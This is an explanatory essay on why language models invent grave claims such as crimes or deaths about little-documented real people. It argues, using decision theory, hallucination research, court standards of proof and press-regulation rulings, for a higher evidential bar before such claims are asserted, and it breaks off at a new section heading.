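# Raising the evidential bar for grave claims about named real people

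## What a grave claim is and why models make false ones

A language model is a program, trained on a large body of text, that answers questions by producing a likely continuation piece by piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people use them to look up other people. Suppose a landlord enters the name of a prospective tenant, a piano tuner who appears online only in a choir programme and two lines of a parish newsletter. The model replies that he grew up in Leeds, learned his trade in Newark, and served eight months for fraud in 2014. There was no fraud and no trial, but nothing in the reply marks that claim as less reliable than the other two. In a real case described in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), ChatGPT falsely said that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons.

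Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a model a hallucination. Most hallucinations, such as a wrong opening year for a bridge, do little harm. A grave claim is a factual statement that would seriously harm a person or their family if it were false, above all a claim of death, crime, illness or suicide. A claim's severity is how much harm it would do if false, which is separate from how likely it is to be false.

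A named person here means any real individual whom readers can identify, by name or by other details. A description like "the piano tuner in that village" may be enough. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which documents a family of open models, includes in its defamation tests the case of a description that identifies one private person but gets the biography wrong.

### Death, crime, illness and suicide

A false report of death first hurts the person's relatives and friends, who can spend hours grieving. It is also the easiest of the four grave claims to refute while the person is alive, because they can answer a phone call. Most of the harm ends once the report is refuted.

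A false claim that someone committed a crime harms that person, through jobs, tenancies and custody disputes. It is hard to check because records are spread across many separate courts, people share names, and a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that no record exists. The stigma also lasts. *AI Gossip* (2025), an essay on the harm that chatbots' talk about people can do, uses an example from the legal scholar Daniel Solove to illustrate how stigma can make groups and opportunities feel closed to someone. The example is a man in his mid-thirties who spent a short time in prison as a juvenile and has had a clean record since. His imprisonment was real, but a false claim of a conviction could do the same to someone who has never been to court.

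Claims about illness are even harder to check, because medical records are private. The subject can disprove such a claim only by showing those records to people who had no right to ask about them.

A false claim of suicide usually concerns someone who has died and cannot respond to it, so the harm falls on their parents, partners and children. An official finding on the cause of death may take months and may never be made public. If the death is real and only the cause is wrong, every part of the claim that a reader can easily check is true, which makes the false part more believable.

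### The ladder of criminal status

Claims about crimes also come in degrees. Anyone can make an accusation. An arrest means police detained someone on suspicion. A charge means a prosecutor, or in some places the police, thought the evidence worth putting before a court. The court convicts if it finds guilt proved and acquits if it does not. A higher court can later reverse a conviction. Legal systems vary in the details and sometimes in the order.

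Moving a person one rung up this ladder is a grave error. "Charged with assault" and "convicted of assault" differ by one word, and the rest of the sentence (name, town, date, offence) can be accurate. Leaving out later events does similar damage. If a court convicted a man in 2020 and an appeal court cleared him in 2022, an answer that ends in 2020 contains no false sentence but still leaves the reader believing that he is a criminal. Models are prone to this error because their training text stops at some date, and because a local paper that reported the arrest may never have reported that the charge was dropped.

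### Probability, calibration and coverage

The tuner either committed fraud or didn't. A model has only the evidence in its training text and in anything it looks up, and that evidence gives the claim some probability of being correct. The evidential bar, or threshold (t in formulas), is the probability that a claim must reach before the model asserts it.

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the share of its claims that prove true. When a calibrated forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. But Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that a forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated and useless. Calibration also doesn't by itself protect the people a model makes claims about. If a calibrated model asserted every accusation of a crime that it rated at 90%,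 about one in ten of them would be false.

A model protects people by abstaining, which means declining to assert an answer, for instance by replying "I don't know". Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The second and last rows below are calculated from the paper's figures.

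| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Coverage | 48% | 99% |
| Right, of all questions | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Right, of questions answered | 46% | 24% |

o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Because these are two different models, the gap in wrong answers does not come from abstention alone, but it shows roughly how much error a headline accuracy figure can hide.

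Newer models do far better. In October 2026, the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to get right, so Argon almost always held back when it didn't know the answer. (The two models in the table would score 33% and 99% by that formula, though on different questions.) Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions asked without search, and so gives more right answers and more wrong ones. The Artificial Analysis questions cover fields such as law, health and software, and a model that holds back properly on those may not do so when asked about the piano tuner.

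### Why thinly documented people fare worst

Kalai and Vempala give the best-known explanation of why models make false claims. They distinguish systematic facts, which follow from rules (572 is smaller than 120,523), from arbitrary facts, which cannot be derived from rules, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday. Most facts about private people are arbitrary, so a model cannot work them out if they are missing from its training text.

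Their argument starts from a statistical estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Given a large sample of facts from some source, the chance that the next fact will be new is roughly the share of the sample made up of facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the birthday mentions in the sample are of birthdays mentioned only once, about a fifth of future mentions will be of birthdays that aren't in the sample.

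In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model trained on that sample learns to match the statistics of its text. The result is a base model. About a fifth of birthday statements in real text would be new to it, so if it matches those statistics well, about a fifth of the birthday statements it produces will be about people whose birthdays weren't in the sample. Nearly all of these statements will be false, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and the model has no way to tell them apart.

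Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extended the result to models that receive questions and may abstain. With at least 99% probability, under their assumptions,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, N is the number of training examples, and δ is a measure of miscalibration. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. That figure is approximate because it leaves out the middle terms. With a hundred million examples, 364 wrong dates and δ at zero, those terms lower the bound by two points, to 18%.

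The theorem applies to some grave claims better than others. Dates of death fit it almost perfectly. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a celebrity's dates, which appear many times, while an ordinary person's may appear in only one obituary. Convictions fit less well. "Does he have a conviction?" has a single wrong answer, so E is 1, the second term becomes 2, and the bound falls below zero, which makes it uninformative. The theorem also treats every candidate answer as equally likely, whereas a model can learn that most people have no criminal record. But once a model starts describing a conviction, the offence, court, year and sentence are all arbitrary details with many possible wrong values. A model also learns how often people *in text* have convictions, and many private individuals appear in print only because of a court case, so it may overestimate how common convictions are.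 That last step is conjecture and not part of the proof.

The bound is also an average, weighted by how often each fact appears in the training text, so Einstein's birthday counts many times as much as the tuner's. Someone who asks only about obscure people should expect a higher error rate.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often facts repeat in the training data. In very simple word-pair models trained on film facts, hallucination rose from about 0% to about 50% as the share of once-seen facts rose from 0% to 100%. They then trained four small language models on 10,000 synthetic biographies, which included attributes such as birth date, home town and employer but no grave ones, and again found less hallucination when fewer facts appeared only once. The size of the effect varied with the model and the data,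 so its direction is more certain than any specific figure.

Larger models show much the same decline in accuracy as subjects become less well known. In *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which had Llama 3.1 70B write biographies, the share of correct claims levelled off much lower for rarely mentioned people than for well-known ones. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports correct answers to 5% of questions about the least-known subjects and 52% about the best-known. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) gives GPT-5 factuality scores of 0.74 to 0.88 on famous topics and 0.50 to 0.63 on obscure ones, though the topics were rivers, disasters and cars rather than people.

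Some evidence from recent models points the other way. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted 600 subjects by how well known they are and found that GPT-5.4's precision, the share of its statements that were correct, barely changed, at 0.757 for the least known, 0.745 for the middle group and 0.792 for the best known. The share of the available information it produced changed more, rising from 24% to 39%. *LLMpedia* (2026) had GPT-5-mini write an encyclopedia. As the articles spread to more obscure subjects, demonstrably false claims stayed under 2%, while claims that nobody could verify rose from 4% to 43%.

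So a good current model may respond to obscurity mainly by producing less, which is desirable. The 43% is less reassuring, because an invented conviction for a piano tuner would very likely fall within it, since no source would support or contradict the claim.

Obscurity only partly explains why models make false claims about people. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions that required choosing between scientists. Errors fell when at least one candidate was in the top 1% by fame, from 10.87% to 5.11% in one GPT setting. But the paper traces the errors to learned links between a person and an attribute, such as a prize or an institution, which could override the condition that decided the question. The experiment did not test claims about crime, but if the same holds there, the people at risk include judges, court reporters, witnesses and victims,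 whose names often appear beside criminal charges.

### What later training changes

All of the theory above concerns base models, but developers train chatbots further, partly to reduce hallucination, and often connect them to a search engine. Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a simple counterexample, a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a fixed database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

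Such a system breaks calibration in the theorem's sense, which compares how often a model produces statements with how often they occur in real text. A model that declines every question about obscure people fails that comparison badly. But the probabilities it states when asked could still be very well calibrated in the ordinary sense, so the failure matters little.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved within the same framework that any model which puts weight on statements absent from its training data will, with high probability, hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more data alone does not remove the problem. The 20% in the birthday example therefore does not by itself determine the error rate of the model the landlord consults, which also depends on later training, search, and how readily the model abstains.

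### The two errors

Abstaining more often helps a model avoid false grave claims, such as a fraud conviction the tuner never had, but it also leads the model to withhold true ones. A parent who asks about a new swimming coach may not learn that the coach was convicted of assaulting a child.

In the *Apertus 1.5* defamation tests, the models refused the vast majority of requests for information about private people. They also rejected almost every suggestion of a lawsuit that had never happened, except in the one less widely written language tested. That is good news for the tuner. Whether it is good for the parent depends on whether the same models would also refuse when the conviction is real and well documented, which a count of refusals doesn't show. Given the same evidence, a model with a higher bar asserts fewer false claims but withholds more true ones. Only better evidence, such as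 a court record the model can read, reduces both errors.

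## Why a graver claim needs stronger evidence

Suppose a model has some evidence that the piano tuner served eight months for fraud. It can tell the landlord or leave the claim out. If it makes the claim and the claim is true, the landlord learns something useful, a gain of G. If the claim is false, the tuner loses a flat and perhaps a good deal more, a loss of L. Silence scores 0. When the claim has probability p, making it scores on average

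pG − (1 − p)L

which is better than silence only if

p > L / (L + G)

The right-hand side is the evidential bar. If a false claim does as much harm as a true one does good, the bar is 50%. If it does 99 times as much harm (L = 99G), the bar is 99%. The basic argument for a higher bar on grave claims combines this calculation with the premise that a false report of fraud hurts the tuner many times more than a true one helps the landlord.

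### The bar as a penalty

People who test or train models usually write the same rule as a penalty. If the bar is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then breaks even when the probability of being right is t.

| Bar (t) | Points lost for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

(The 2025 preprint from OpenAI prints the penalty at 75% as 2, which is a slip. Its own formula gives 3.)

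Kalai and colleagues mostly use a variant in which a wrong answer scores 0 and an abstention scores t, because they find its incentive easier to understand. If a blank earns 75% credit, guessing raises your average score only when you are more than 75% sure. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, so at a bar of 85% a right answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85. The average score for answering is then p − t, where p is the probability of being right. All these scoring rules are the same scale, shifted or stretched, so under each of them answering and abstaining have the same average score when p equals t.

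The idea long predates language models. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the version based on penalties, in which the system rejects an input whenever the expected penalty for classifying it exceeds the penalty for rejecting it. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.01 for a rejection, the system should classify only when it is more than 99% sure.

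All of this takes p as given. A scoring rule provides an incentive, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out, but it doesn't ensure that the model knows its true chance of being right. A model that assigns a 99.5% probability to an invented criminal conviction will still clear a 99% bar.

### What silence costs

Scoring silence at 0 suits the landlord reasonably well. It doesn't suit the parent who asks about a swimming coach with a real conviction for assaulting a child. There, silence about a true claim has a cost of its own, C. Silence now scores −pC on average, and asserting the claim is better when

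p > L / (L + G + C)

Only the sum of G and C matters here, so one could include C in G and keep the first formula. C has its own term because people who worry about false accusations tend to forget it. The invented numbers below illustrate how much C can matter.

| Case | L | G | C | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord asks about the tuner | 99 | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| Parent asks about the coach | 99 | 1 | 20 | 82.5% |
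| Same parent, and the model also explains how to request an official background check | 99 | 1 | 5 | 94% |

In the last row, the model sends the parent to someone who can find out, which makes withholding the claim less risky for the child. The model can then require stronger evidence before making the claim itself. Such a referral is often the best response to a grave claim that is only half supported.

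Silence can also do harm if it reveals that the model has seen something suspicious. Suppose a model answers "I found no record of a conviction" for most people, but "I can't discuss that" when it has seen suspicious text about the person. Landlords will soon learn what the second reply means. For silence to score near 0 on a false claim, the model has to give the same reply about everyone for whom the evidence falls below the bar.

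### Rare claims and grave claims

The amount of evidence needed to reach a 99% bar depends on how likely the claim was to begin with. Suppose one in 10,000 people with the tuner's background has a fraud conviction like the one he supposedly has. The model finds a web page calling him a fraudster, and such pages are 100 times more likely to exist for people with such a conviction than for people without one.

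A page saying that a man has a conviction can sound damning and still probably be false. Suppose that among a million people like him, 100 have the conviction and 999,900 don't. If all 100 have such a page, and so does one in a hundred of the others, then 9,999 people have a false one. Only 100 of the 10,099 pages, or about 1%, are true.

The claim starts at odds of 1 to 9,999. Evidence of strength 100 multiplies those odds by 100, giving 100 to 9,999, or a probability of about 1%. A single source of strength 1,000 would bring the probability to about 9%. Two independent sources of strength 1,000 would together multiply the starting odds by a million, bringing the probability to just over 99%.

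That calculation assumes the sources are independent. If fifty websites copy one report, they count as one source, and the probability stays at 9%. Even partial copying removes most of the value of a second report. Suppose the second site reprints, unchecked, half of what the first publishes. Its agreement can then at most double the odds, because the second report would appear at least half the time even if the first were false. The resulting probability is under 17%. Newsrooms that insist on two independent sources rely on this arithmetic, knowingly or not. A language model has difficulty applying it because its training text may contain the same agency story fifty times with nothing to show where the copies came from.

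Putting the two halves together, a model should make a claim when

prior odds × strength of evidence > L / (G + C)

With C at zero, the evidence has to be at least this strong:

| | As likely as not beforehand | 1 in 10,000 beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| False claim does as much harm as a true one does good | 1 | 9,999 |
| False claim does 99 times as much harm | 99 | 989,901 |

Severity multiplies the required evidence by 99 and rarity multiplies it by 9,999. These factors are separate and often don't occur together. The claim that a stranger won a particular raffle in 1987 is unlikely but harmless. The claim that a man born in 1905 has died is grave, but his date of birth alone makes it almost certain. People who say that serious allegations need stronger evidence may mean that serious things are rare or that mistakes about them are harmful, and only the second is a reason to raise the bar.

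### Belief and assertion

None of this is a reason to lower p. If the evidence makes the tuner's conviction 97% likely and the bar is 99%, the model should leave the claim out of its answer, not report the probability as 60%.

Lowering the probability in this way throws away information, and a developer who also raises the bar counts the same worry twice. Suppose the model then finds him listed in a court index, and such a listing is ten times more likely if the conviction is real than if it isn't. Starting from 97%, the probability rises to 99.7% and clears the bar. Starting from 60%, it reaches only 94%, and the model withholds a well-supported fact.

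There is some evidence that a model's confidence is separate from the bar it uses to decide whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured the confidence of Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, and then let it choose freely whether to answer in 1,000 trials. It tended to answer when its confidence was above 38.6% and to abstain below that. By the penalty formula, this bar would suit a system that lost about 0.63 points for a wrong answer and gained one point for a right one. The model was not told of any stakes in those trials, so the figure describes a default, not a bar for claims about someone's criminal record. If the same default applied to such claims, it would be far too low.

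A model can't avoid the problem by always giving a probability in place of a flat claim, because a stated probability is also an assertion. "There is a 30% chance that your new neighbour abused a child" may be calibrated and could still ruin the neighbour's life. Hedging makes a false claim less harmful but also makes a true one less useful, so it lowers the required probability only if the harm falls by a larger proportion than the usefulness. Suppose "he may have a conviction for fraud" does the tuner three-quarters of the harm of the flat claim if false, and the landlord half the good if true. If the flat claim needs a probability of 99%, the hedged version needs 99.3%.

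### Standards of proof

Courts have argued about this problem for much longer than computer scientists have. John Kaplan, an American law professor, put it into decision theory in 1968. By his formula, which *The Uncertainty of Proof* sets out, a jury should convict when the probability of guilt satisfies

P > 1 / (1 + Dg/Di)

where Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di the harm of convicting an innocent one. This is the bar derived above, with L as Di, C as Dg and no separate gain. If convicting the innocent is ten times as bad as acquitting the guilty, the jury needs about 91%. If the two errors are equally bad, it needs 50%, which is the usual standard in civil cases (disputes between private parties, for example over money).

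MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* raises the objection that a juror's job might be to find the truth, not to maximise utility. That seems right, but a juror who cares only about the truth will still sometimes be 80% sure, and wanting the truth doesn't determine whether 80% is enough.

The best-known judicial statement that the gravity of an allegation matters comes from the High Court of Australia in *Briginshaw v Briginshaw* (1938). Frederick Briginshaw sought a divorce for his wife's adultery, and the evidence consisted of disputed conversations. The trial judge said, "I do not know what to believe." He thought the probabilities might favour the husband but was not satisfied beyond reasonable doubt. The High Court held that he had applied the wrong standard, since divorce did not require criminal proof, but it upheld his decision to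 refuse the divorce.

Lawyers still quote Justice Dixon's reasons. A civil court needs "reasonable satisfaction", and he thought that whether it is reached depends on the seriousness of the allegation, the inherent unlikelihood of the event and the gravity of the consequences. Dixon put all three in one sentence without separating them, but in the terms used here, the unlikelihood belongs to the prior odds and the other two belong mostly to L. He insisted that he was not inventing a third standard between the civil and criminal ones.

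He noted that evidence good enough to settle which of two dates an admitted event fell on might be far too weak to establish "grave moral delinquency". He also cited an old libel case in which Justice Best wanted strong proof that the offence had happened but would act on slight grounds about which county it happened in. Similarly, when a model writes that someone was convicted, the conviction itself needs very strong evidence, but details such as the name of the courthouse may not. Chris Nowlan notes in a commentary on *Briginshaw* that Australia later put the principle into statute, in section 140(2) of its Evidence Act.

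In the English case *Re H* (1996), which concerned whether children were at risk of abuse, Lord Nicholls observed that fraud is usually less likely than negligence, and deliberate injury usually less likely than an accident. According to the extract in *Evidence allowed*, he added that this does not raise the standard of proof for serious allegations, but only means that a court should weigh how probable the event was to start with. Like Dixon, Nicholls took unlikelihood into account, but he left out Dixon's point about the stakes.

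Courts and lawyers nonetheless kept reading *Re H* as requiring stronger proof for more serious allegations. Law Gazette describes attempts to clear up the confusion in 2001 and 2005. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, tried again in *Re B* (2008). Family Law's *Standard of proof in care proceedings is balance of probabilities* (2008) reported that Baroness Hale announced "loud and clear" that the standard for the facts behind a care order was the "simple balance of probabilities", meaning more likely than not. That standard stayed the same however grave the accusation or its results might be. According to the summary in 4PB's *Re B (Children)*, Lord Nicholls' words did not suggest otherwise.

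Hale also corrected the assumption that serious things are always rare. *In re B (Children)* quotes the statement that there is "no logical or necessary connection between seriousness and probability". Lord Hoffmann had said that it takes better evidence to show that an animal in Regent's Park was a lioness than that it was an Alsatian. Hale replied that this depends on where the animal is seen, since an animal next to the lions' enclosure when the door is open may be more likely to be a lion than a dog. LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure* records that in 2009 the new Supreme Court applied the same fixed standard to identifying which of several people had hurt a child.

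*Re B* rejects outright the idea that stakes should move a threshold, which seems to count against a higher bar for grave claims. But care cases differ from the tuner's case. Hale pointed out that the consequences are serious either way, since a court may break up a family or leave a child with an abuser. When L and C are both huge and roughly equal, the formula puts the bar at about 50%, however grave the matter. The stakes in the landlord's question are not balanced in this way.

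A court also has to reach a finding. Lord Hoffmann explained in the same case, in a speech reposted by Stop Injustice Now (2008), that a court cannot find that something "might have happened". If the party with the burden of proof fails to prove an event, the law treats it as if it never occurred. A model does not have to reach a finding, so it can decline to discuss the tuner's record without declaring him innocent. That option makes a bar far above 50% workable.

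English judges who thought they were applying a sliding scale applied it inconsistently for years, and a model could do the same. A model with a few fixed bars, including one for grave claims, would be easier to check than one that adjusts its bar to how serious each claim is.

### Inductive risk

In 1953 the philosopher of science Richard Rudner argued, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. He argued that the strength required depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we want much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

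Richard Jeffrey answered in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses. They can instead report probabilities and let the people who use the drug or the buckles weigh the consequences of error. Rudner had anticipated this objection. He argued that announcing a probability of 97% means accepting that the evidence supports 97%, and someone must decide when that figure is good enough to publish.

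Jeffrey's division of labour fits a chatbot poorly, whoever is right about science. It assumes that the person who receives the probability also suffers the consequences of an error, or at least cares about them. The landlord suffers almost none if he turns away an honest tenant, because he lets the flat to the next applicant and never finds out he was wrong.

### Should stakes change what it is reasonable to believe?

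Some philosophers go further than Rudner and apply the idea to private belief. In *Radical Moral Encroachment*, which is mainly about racist beliefs, Basu argues that the evidence needed to justify a belief can depend on the moral stakes. In a much-discussed case, the historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at his Washington club in 1995 when a woman took him for an attendant and asked him to fetch her coat. Suppose nearly all the other Black men in the building that night were staff, so her guess was likely to be right. A defender of moral encroachment can hold that she still wasn't justified in believing it, because the belief would wrong him and so needed better evidence.

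Sarah Moss and Renée Bolinger defend related views. Moss argues that someone forming an opinion about a person often has a moral duty to keep in mind that this person may be an exception to the statistics, and that a belief ignoring this possibility is not knowledge. Bolinger focuses on accepting a claim, which means acting as if it were true, and on the harm that builds up when many people make the same mistake about the same kind of person.

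That last point applies especially to language models. Ten landlords who ask the same model about the tuner may all get the same invented conviction, whereas their own hunches would lead them to different mistakes. The tuner could then have nowhere to live, instead of losing one flat. L should therefore include the harm from a model repeating a claim to everyone who asks, since telling ten people can do more than ten times the harm of telling one.

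The standard objection is that stakes should not affect belief. Critics, as Basu describes them, think that only epistemic considerations, the ones that bear on truth and evidence, can justify a belief. Gardiner's *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* discusses the belief that a woman at a firm is probably an administrative assistant, based on the fact that most women there are. It contrasts moral encroachment with evidentialism, the view that evidence and truth alone determine justification. The critics also make the good point that if bad consequences can raise the standard for a belief, good ones should be able to lower it. A mother might then be entitled to believe in her son's innocence because it would be so much better for the family.

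A higher bar for grave claims is justified even if the critics of moral encroachment are right, though anyone who accepts moral encroachment has a further reason to support it. The derivation at the start of the section concerned whether to tell the landlord and left the probability of the claim unchanged. Even a strict evidentialist can agree that telling people things has consequences. The symmetry is also harmless when applied to assertion, because the cost C lowers the bar when silence would endanger a child, as it should.

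### Accusations from bare statistics

A harder problem is that some evidence seems unfit to support an accusation, however probable it makes the charge. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo at which 1,000 people watched and only 499 paid. Each spectator is more likely than not to have sneaked in, yet it would be absurd for the organisers to win a lawsuit against every one of them. If only five people had paid, the chance that any given spectator sneaked in would be 99.5%, and a model with a 99% threshold would accuse all 1,000 by name, including the five who paid.

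Raising L does not solve the problem. With a bar of 99.9%, the same thing happens at a rodeo with 10,000 spectators and five tickets sold. The problem seems to be that the evidence has nothing to do with the person accused. If he had bought a ticket, the evidence against him would look almost exactly the same. By contrast, a court record of a guilty plea would be much less likely to exist if he were innocent. The same is true of a DNA match, even though it is also statistical evidence, because an innocent man's DNA would probably not match.

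Dixon seems to have had a similar worry in *Briginshaw*, where he wrote that a court must feel "an actual persuasion" and cannot rely on a "mere mechanical comparison of probabilities". In a passage that Harvard Wiki reproduces, Cohen also wanted a notion of probability that could produce reasonable belief.

To address this objection, the rule should require evidence about the particular person, as well as a high probability, before a model makes a grave claim. The added requirement matters because a model trained on text that mentions private people mostly in court reports could become quite confident that someone has a conviction based on that pattern alone, without a single document that records what the person did.

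### Who sets the price, and who benefits

The formulas require numbers for harm, which nobody has. OpenAI's preprint accepts that the ideal penalty would reflect likely real-world harm but calls this impractical, because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. Kalai and colleagues agree that harm depends on context. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong figure for how many people an elevator can carry. They propose stating the penalty in the prompt, which makes a test fair but doesn't settle what the penalty should be. Half a century after Kaplan, legal scholars still disagree about the values of the four possible trial outcomes. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) examines the same approach for sanctions imposed on people who might offend in future.

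Still, any evidential bar implies a ratio between the harm of a false claim and the benefit of a correct one, even if nobody states it. A model with a single 50% bar for everything behaves as if a false murder accusation were only as bad as a correct answer is good, which almost nobody believes. We can be confident that the ratio for a false conviction is well above 1 without knowing whether it is 50 or 200.

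Raising the ratio from 50 to 200 moves the bar only from 98% to 99.5%, but it requires evidence four times as strong. For the tuner, two independent sources of strength 1,000 would be enough at a ratio of 50 but not at 200, so the remaining uncertainty about the ratio can change the result. The formula therefore supports a much higher bar for grave claims with some confidence, but it gives rather weak support to any exact figure.

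What goes into L also matters. If a developer measured harm by lost earnings, as a court might when calculating damages, a banker would get a higher bar than a cleaner. Setting L by the kind of claim avoids that. There is also a fairness problem, because the landlord gains while the tuner, who never agreed to the exchange, bears the loss. If we add their interests together, that counts as acceptable whenever the total is positive. Someone who thinks the tuner has a right not to be harmed for the landlord's convenience will want a higher bar than the formula gives.

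A high bar could also protect powerful wrongdoers, such as a minister who takes bribes. The formula partly addresses this, because voters' strong interest in knowing makes G and C larger. With L at 99, G at 5 and C at 15, the bar drops to about 83%. If a court has convicted the minister, the records usually provide enough evidence to clear any sensible bar.

The objection still applies where there has been no trial. Rich and well-connected people can pay for silence, threaten to sue and settle in private. The evidence then stays thin, p stays low, and the model leaves out the accusation even though the person may well be guilty. Lowering the bar for everyone would let through the tuner's false conviction along with the minister's real bribes, so a high bar will also protect the minister until somebody finds more evidence against him.

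## How newsrooms, Wikipedia and libel law handle grave claims

Journalists have always had to decide what to print about people when the evidence is incomplete. Few editors would express their standard of evidence as a number. They have rules about checking claims, and in some countries a regulator decides after publication whether a newspaper checked enough.

Three rulings by the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which regulates most British newspapers, suggest that it expects more checking when a mistake would do more harm. In the mildest case, Mail Online wrongly reported that Dyson would no longer be registered in Britain when it moved to Asia. The sentence came word for word from a respected news agency, and many other websites carried it unchallenged. The Editors' Code of Practice Committee (2026), which writes the code that IPSO enforces, records in its handbook that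 IPSO found it reasonable to rely on the agency "in the context of this claim". The publisher broke the code only by failing to offer a correction.

After the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, the Daily Star also relied on an agency when it printed a girl's photograph with a caption saying she was missing. The agency had taken the claim from a Twitter account. The girl was at home, and the name in the caption wasn't hers. According to IPSO's *Deaths and inquests* (2024), the paper argued that it had no reason to doubt the information. IPSO ruled that "given the nature of the claim, greater care should have been taken".

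In the last case, a Teesside paper reported as fact that a man who had admitted another offence was also guilty of blackmail, a charge prosecutors had dropped. The paper's source was a police press release, which many reporters would treat as safe, but the release's list of charges didn't include blackmail. IPSO found a breach "given the seriousness of the claim".

IPSO gave the nature or seriousness of the claim as a reason in both rulings against the papers, although the cases also differ in other ways. Bombings attract hoaxes, and a careful reader could have spotted the contradiction in the press release.

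### Confirming a death

The current Editors' Code, set out in the Editors' Code of Practice Committee's *The Code in full* (2025), requires sensitivity towards people in grief and care over accuracy, but has no separate rule on how to confirm a death. IPSO's guidance adds that relatives can't veto a report of a death, because it is a matter of public record, but they shouldn't learn of it from a journalist. Impress, a smaller British regulator, advises more specifically in *The do's and don'ts of reporting on death and grief* that, in most circumstances, publishers should not identify the person until the death has been formally confirmed and someone has told the family.

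The Lincolnshire Echo broke the Editors' Code by correctly reporting that a local woman had died in a terrorist attack in Tunisia, when her family knew only that she was injured. The Editors' Code of Practice Committee's *Intrusion into grief or shock* recounts that the paper waited several hours, until multiple confidential sources had told it that she was dead and, wrongly, that her family knew. No official source had confirmed either point, and because the paper relied only on confidential sources, it could not show IPSO that it had taken care.

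The best-known recent failure came on 8 January 2011, after a gunman in Tucson, Arizona, shot congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords in the head. National Public Radio announced that she had died. It had two sources, one in the county sheriff's department and one in a congressman's office, but none at the hospital, where she was in surgery. Other outlets, including CNN, Fox News and the New York Times website, repeated the report. Giffords survived, but her husband, Mark Kelly, saw the report on television while flying to Tucson and for a time believed she was dead.

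This report had two sources, so a newsroom that only counted sources would have passed it, but neither source was in a position to know. A rule requiring only one source would have stopped the report if that source had to be the hospital or the family.

### What counts as a source

The Associated Press (AP, 2024), a news agency whose reports appear in thousands of outlets, sets out its rules on anonymous sources in its *Statement of News Values and Principles*. It accepts anonymous material only if it is factual, vital to the story and unobtainable on the record, and if the source is reliable and in a position to have direct knowledge. A manager must know who the source is and approve the use. AP "routinely seeks and requires more than one source" for such material, with a rare exception for an authoritative figure whose account is so detailed that nobody could doubt it. AP's *When is it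 OK to use anonymous sources* adds that the sources must be independent of each other. Reuters' *Standards & Values* allows the agency to run a story from one anonymous source in exceptional cases, with special authorisation.

The BBC's 2019 guidelines told its journalists to be reluctant to rely on a single source. New guidelines replaced them on 1 September 2025. Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines* reports that the new edition covers impartiality before accuracy.

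None of these rules sets the number of sources by how grave the claim is, such as two for a fraud and three for a murder. At AP and Reuters, the need for more sources depends on whether the source is anonymous. Read literally, AP's rule requires a second source for an anonymous tip about a cabinet reshuffle, but not for a murder charge announced by a named police officer. That is defensible, since a named officer, unlike an anonymous one, answers for a mistake.

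What the sources confirm also matters. The Daily Telegraph obtained a leaked memorandum about a private conversation between Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, and the French ambassador. Two well-placed sources correctly told the paper that the memorandum was genuine, but it recorded a second-hand account given a week after the conversation, and neither source could say whether that account was accurate. The paper printed the contents as fact without asking either woman, and the press regulator IPSO upheld a complaint.

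A language model with a search tool can easily make the same mistake. Suppose it finds a web page accusing the piano tuner of fraud, checks that the page contains the accusation, and cites it. That check doesn't show whether the tuner committed fraud.

### Naming a suspect

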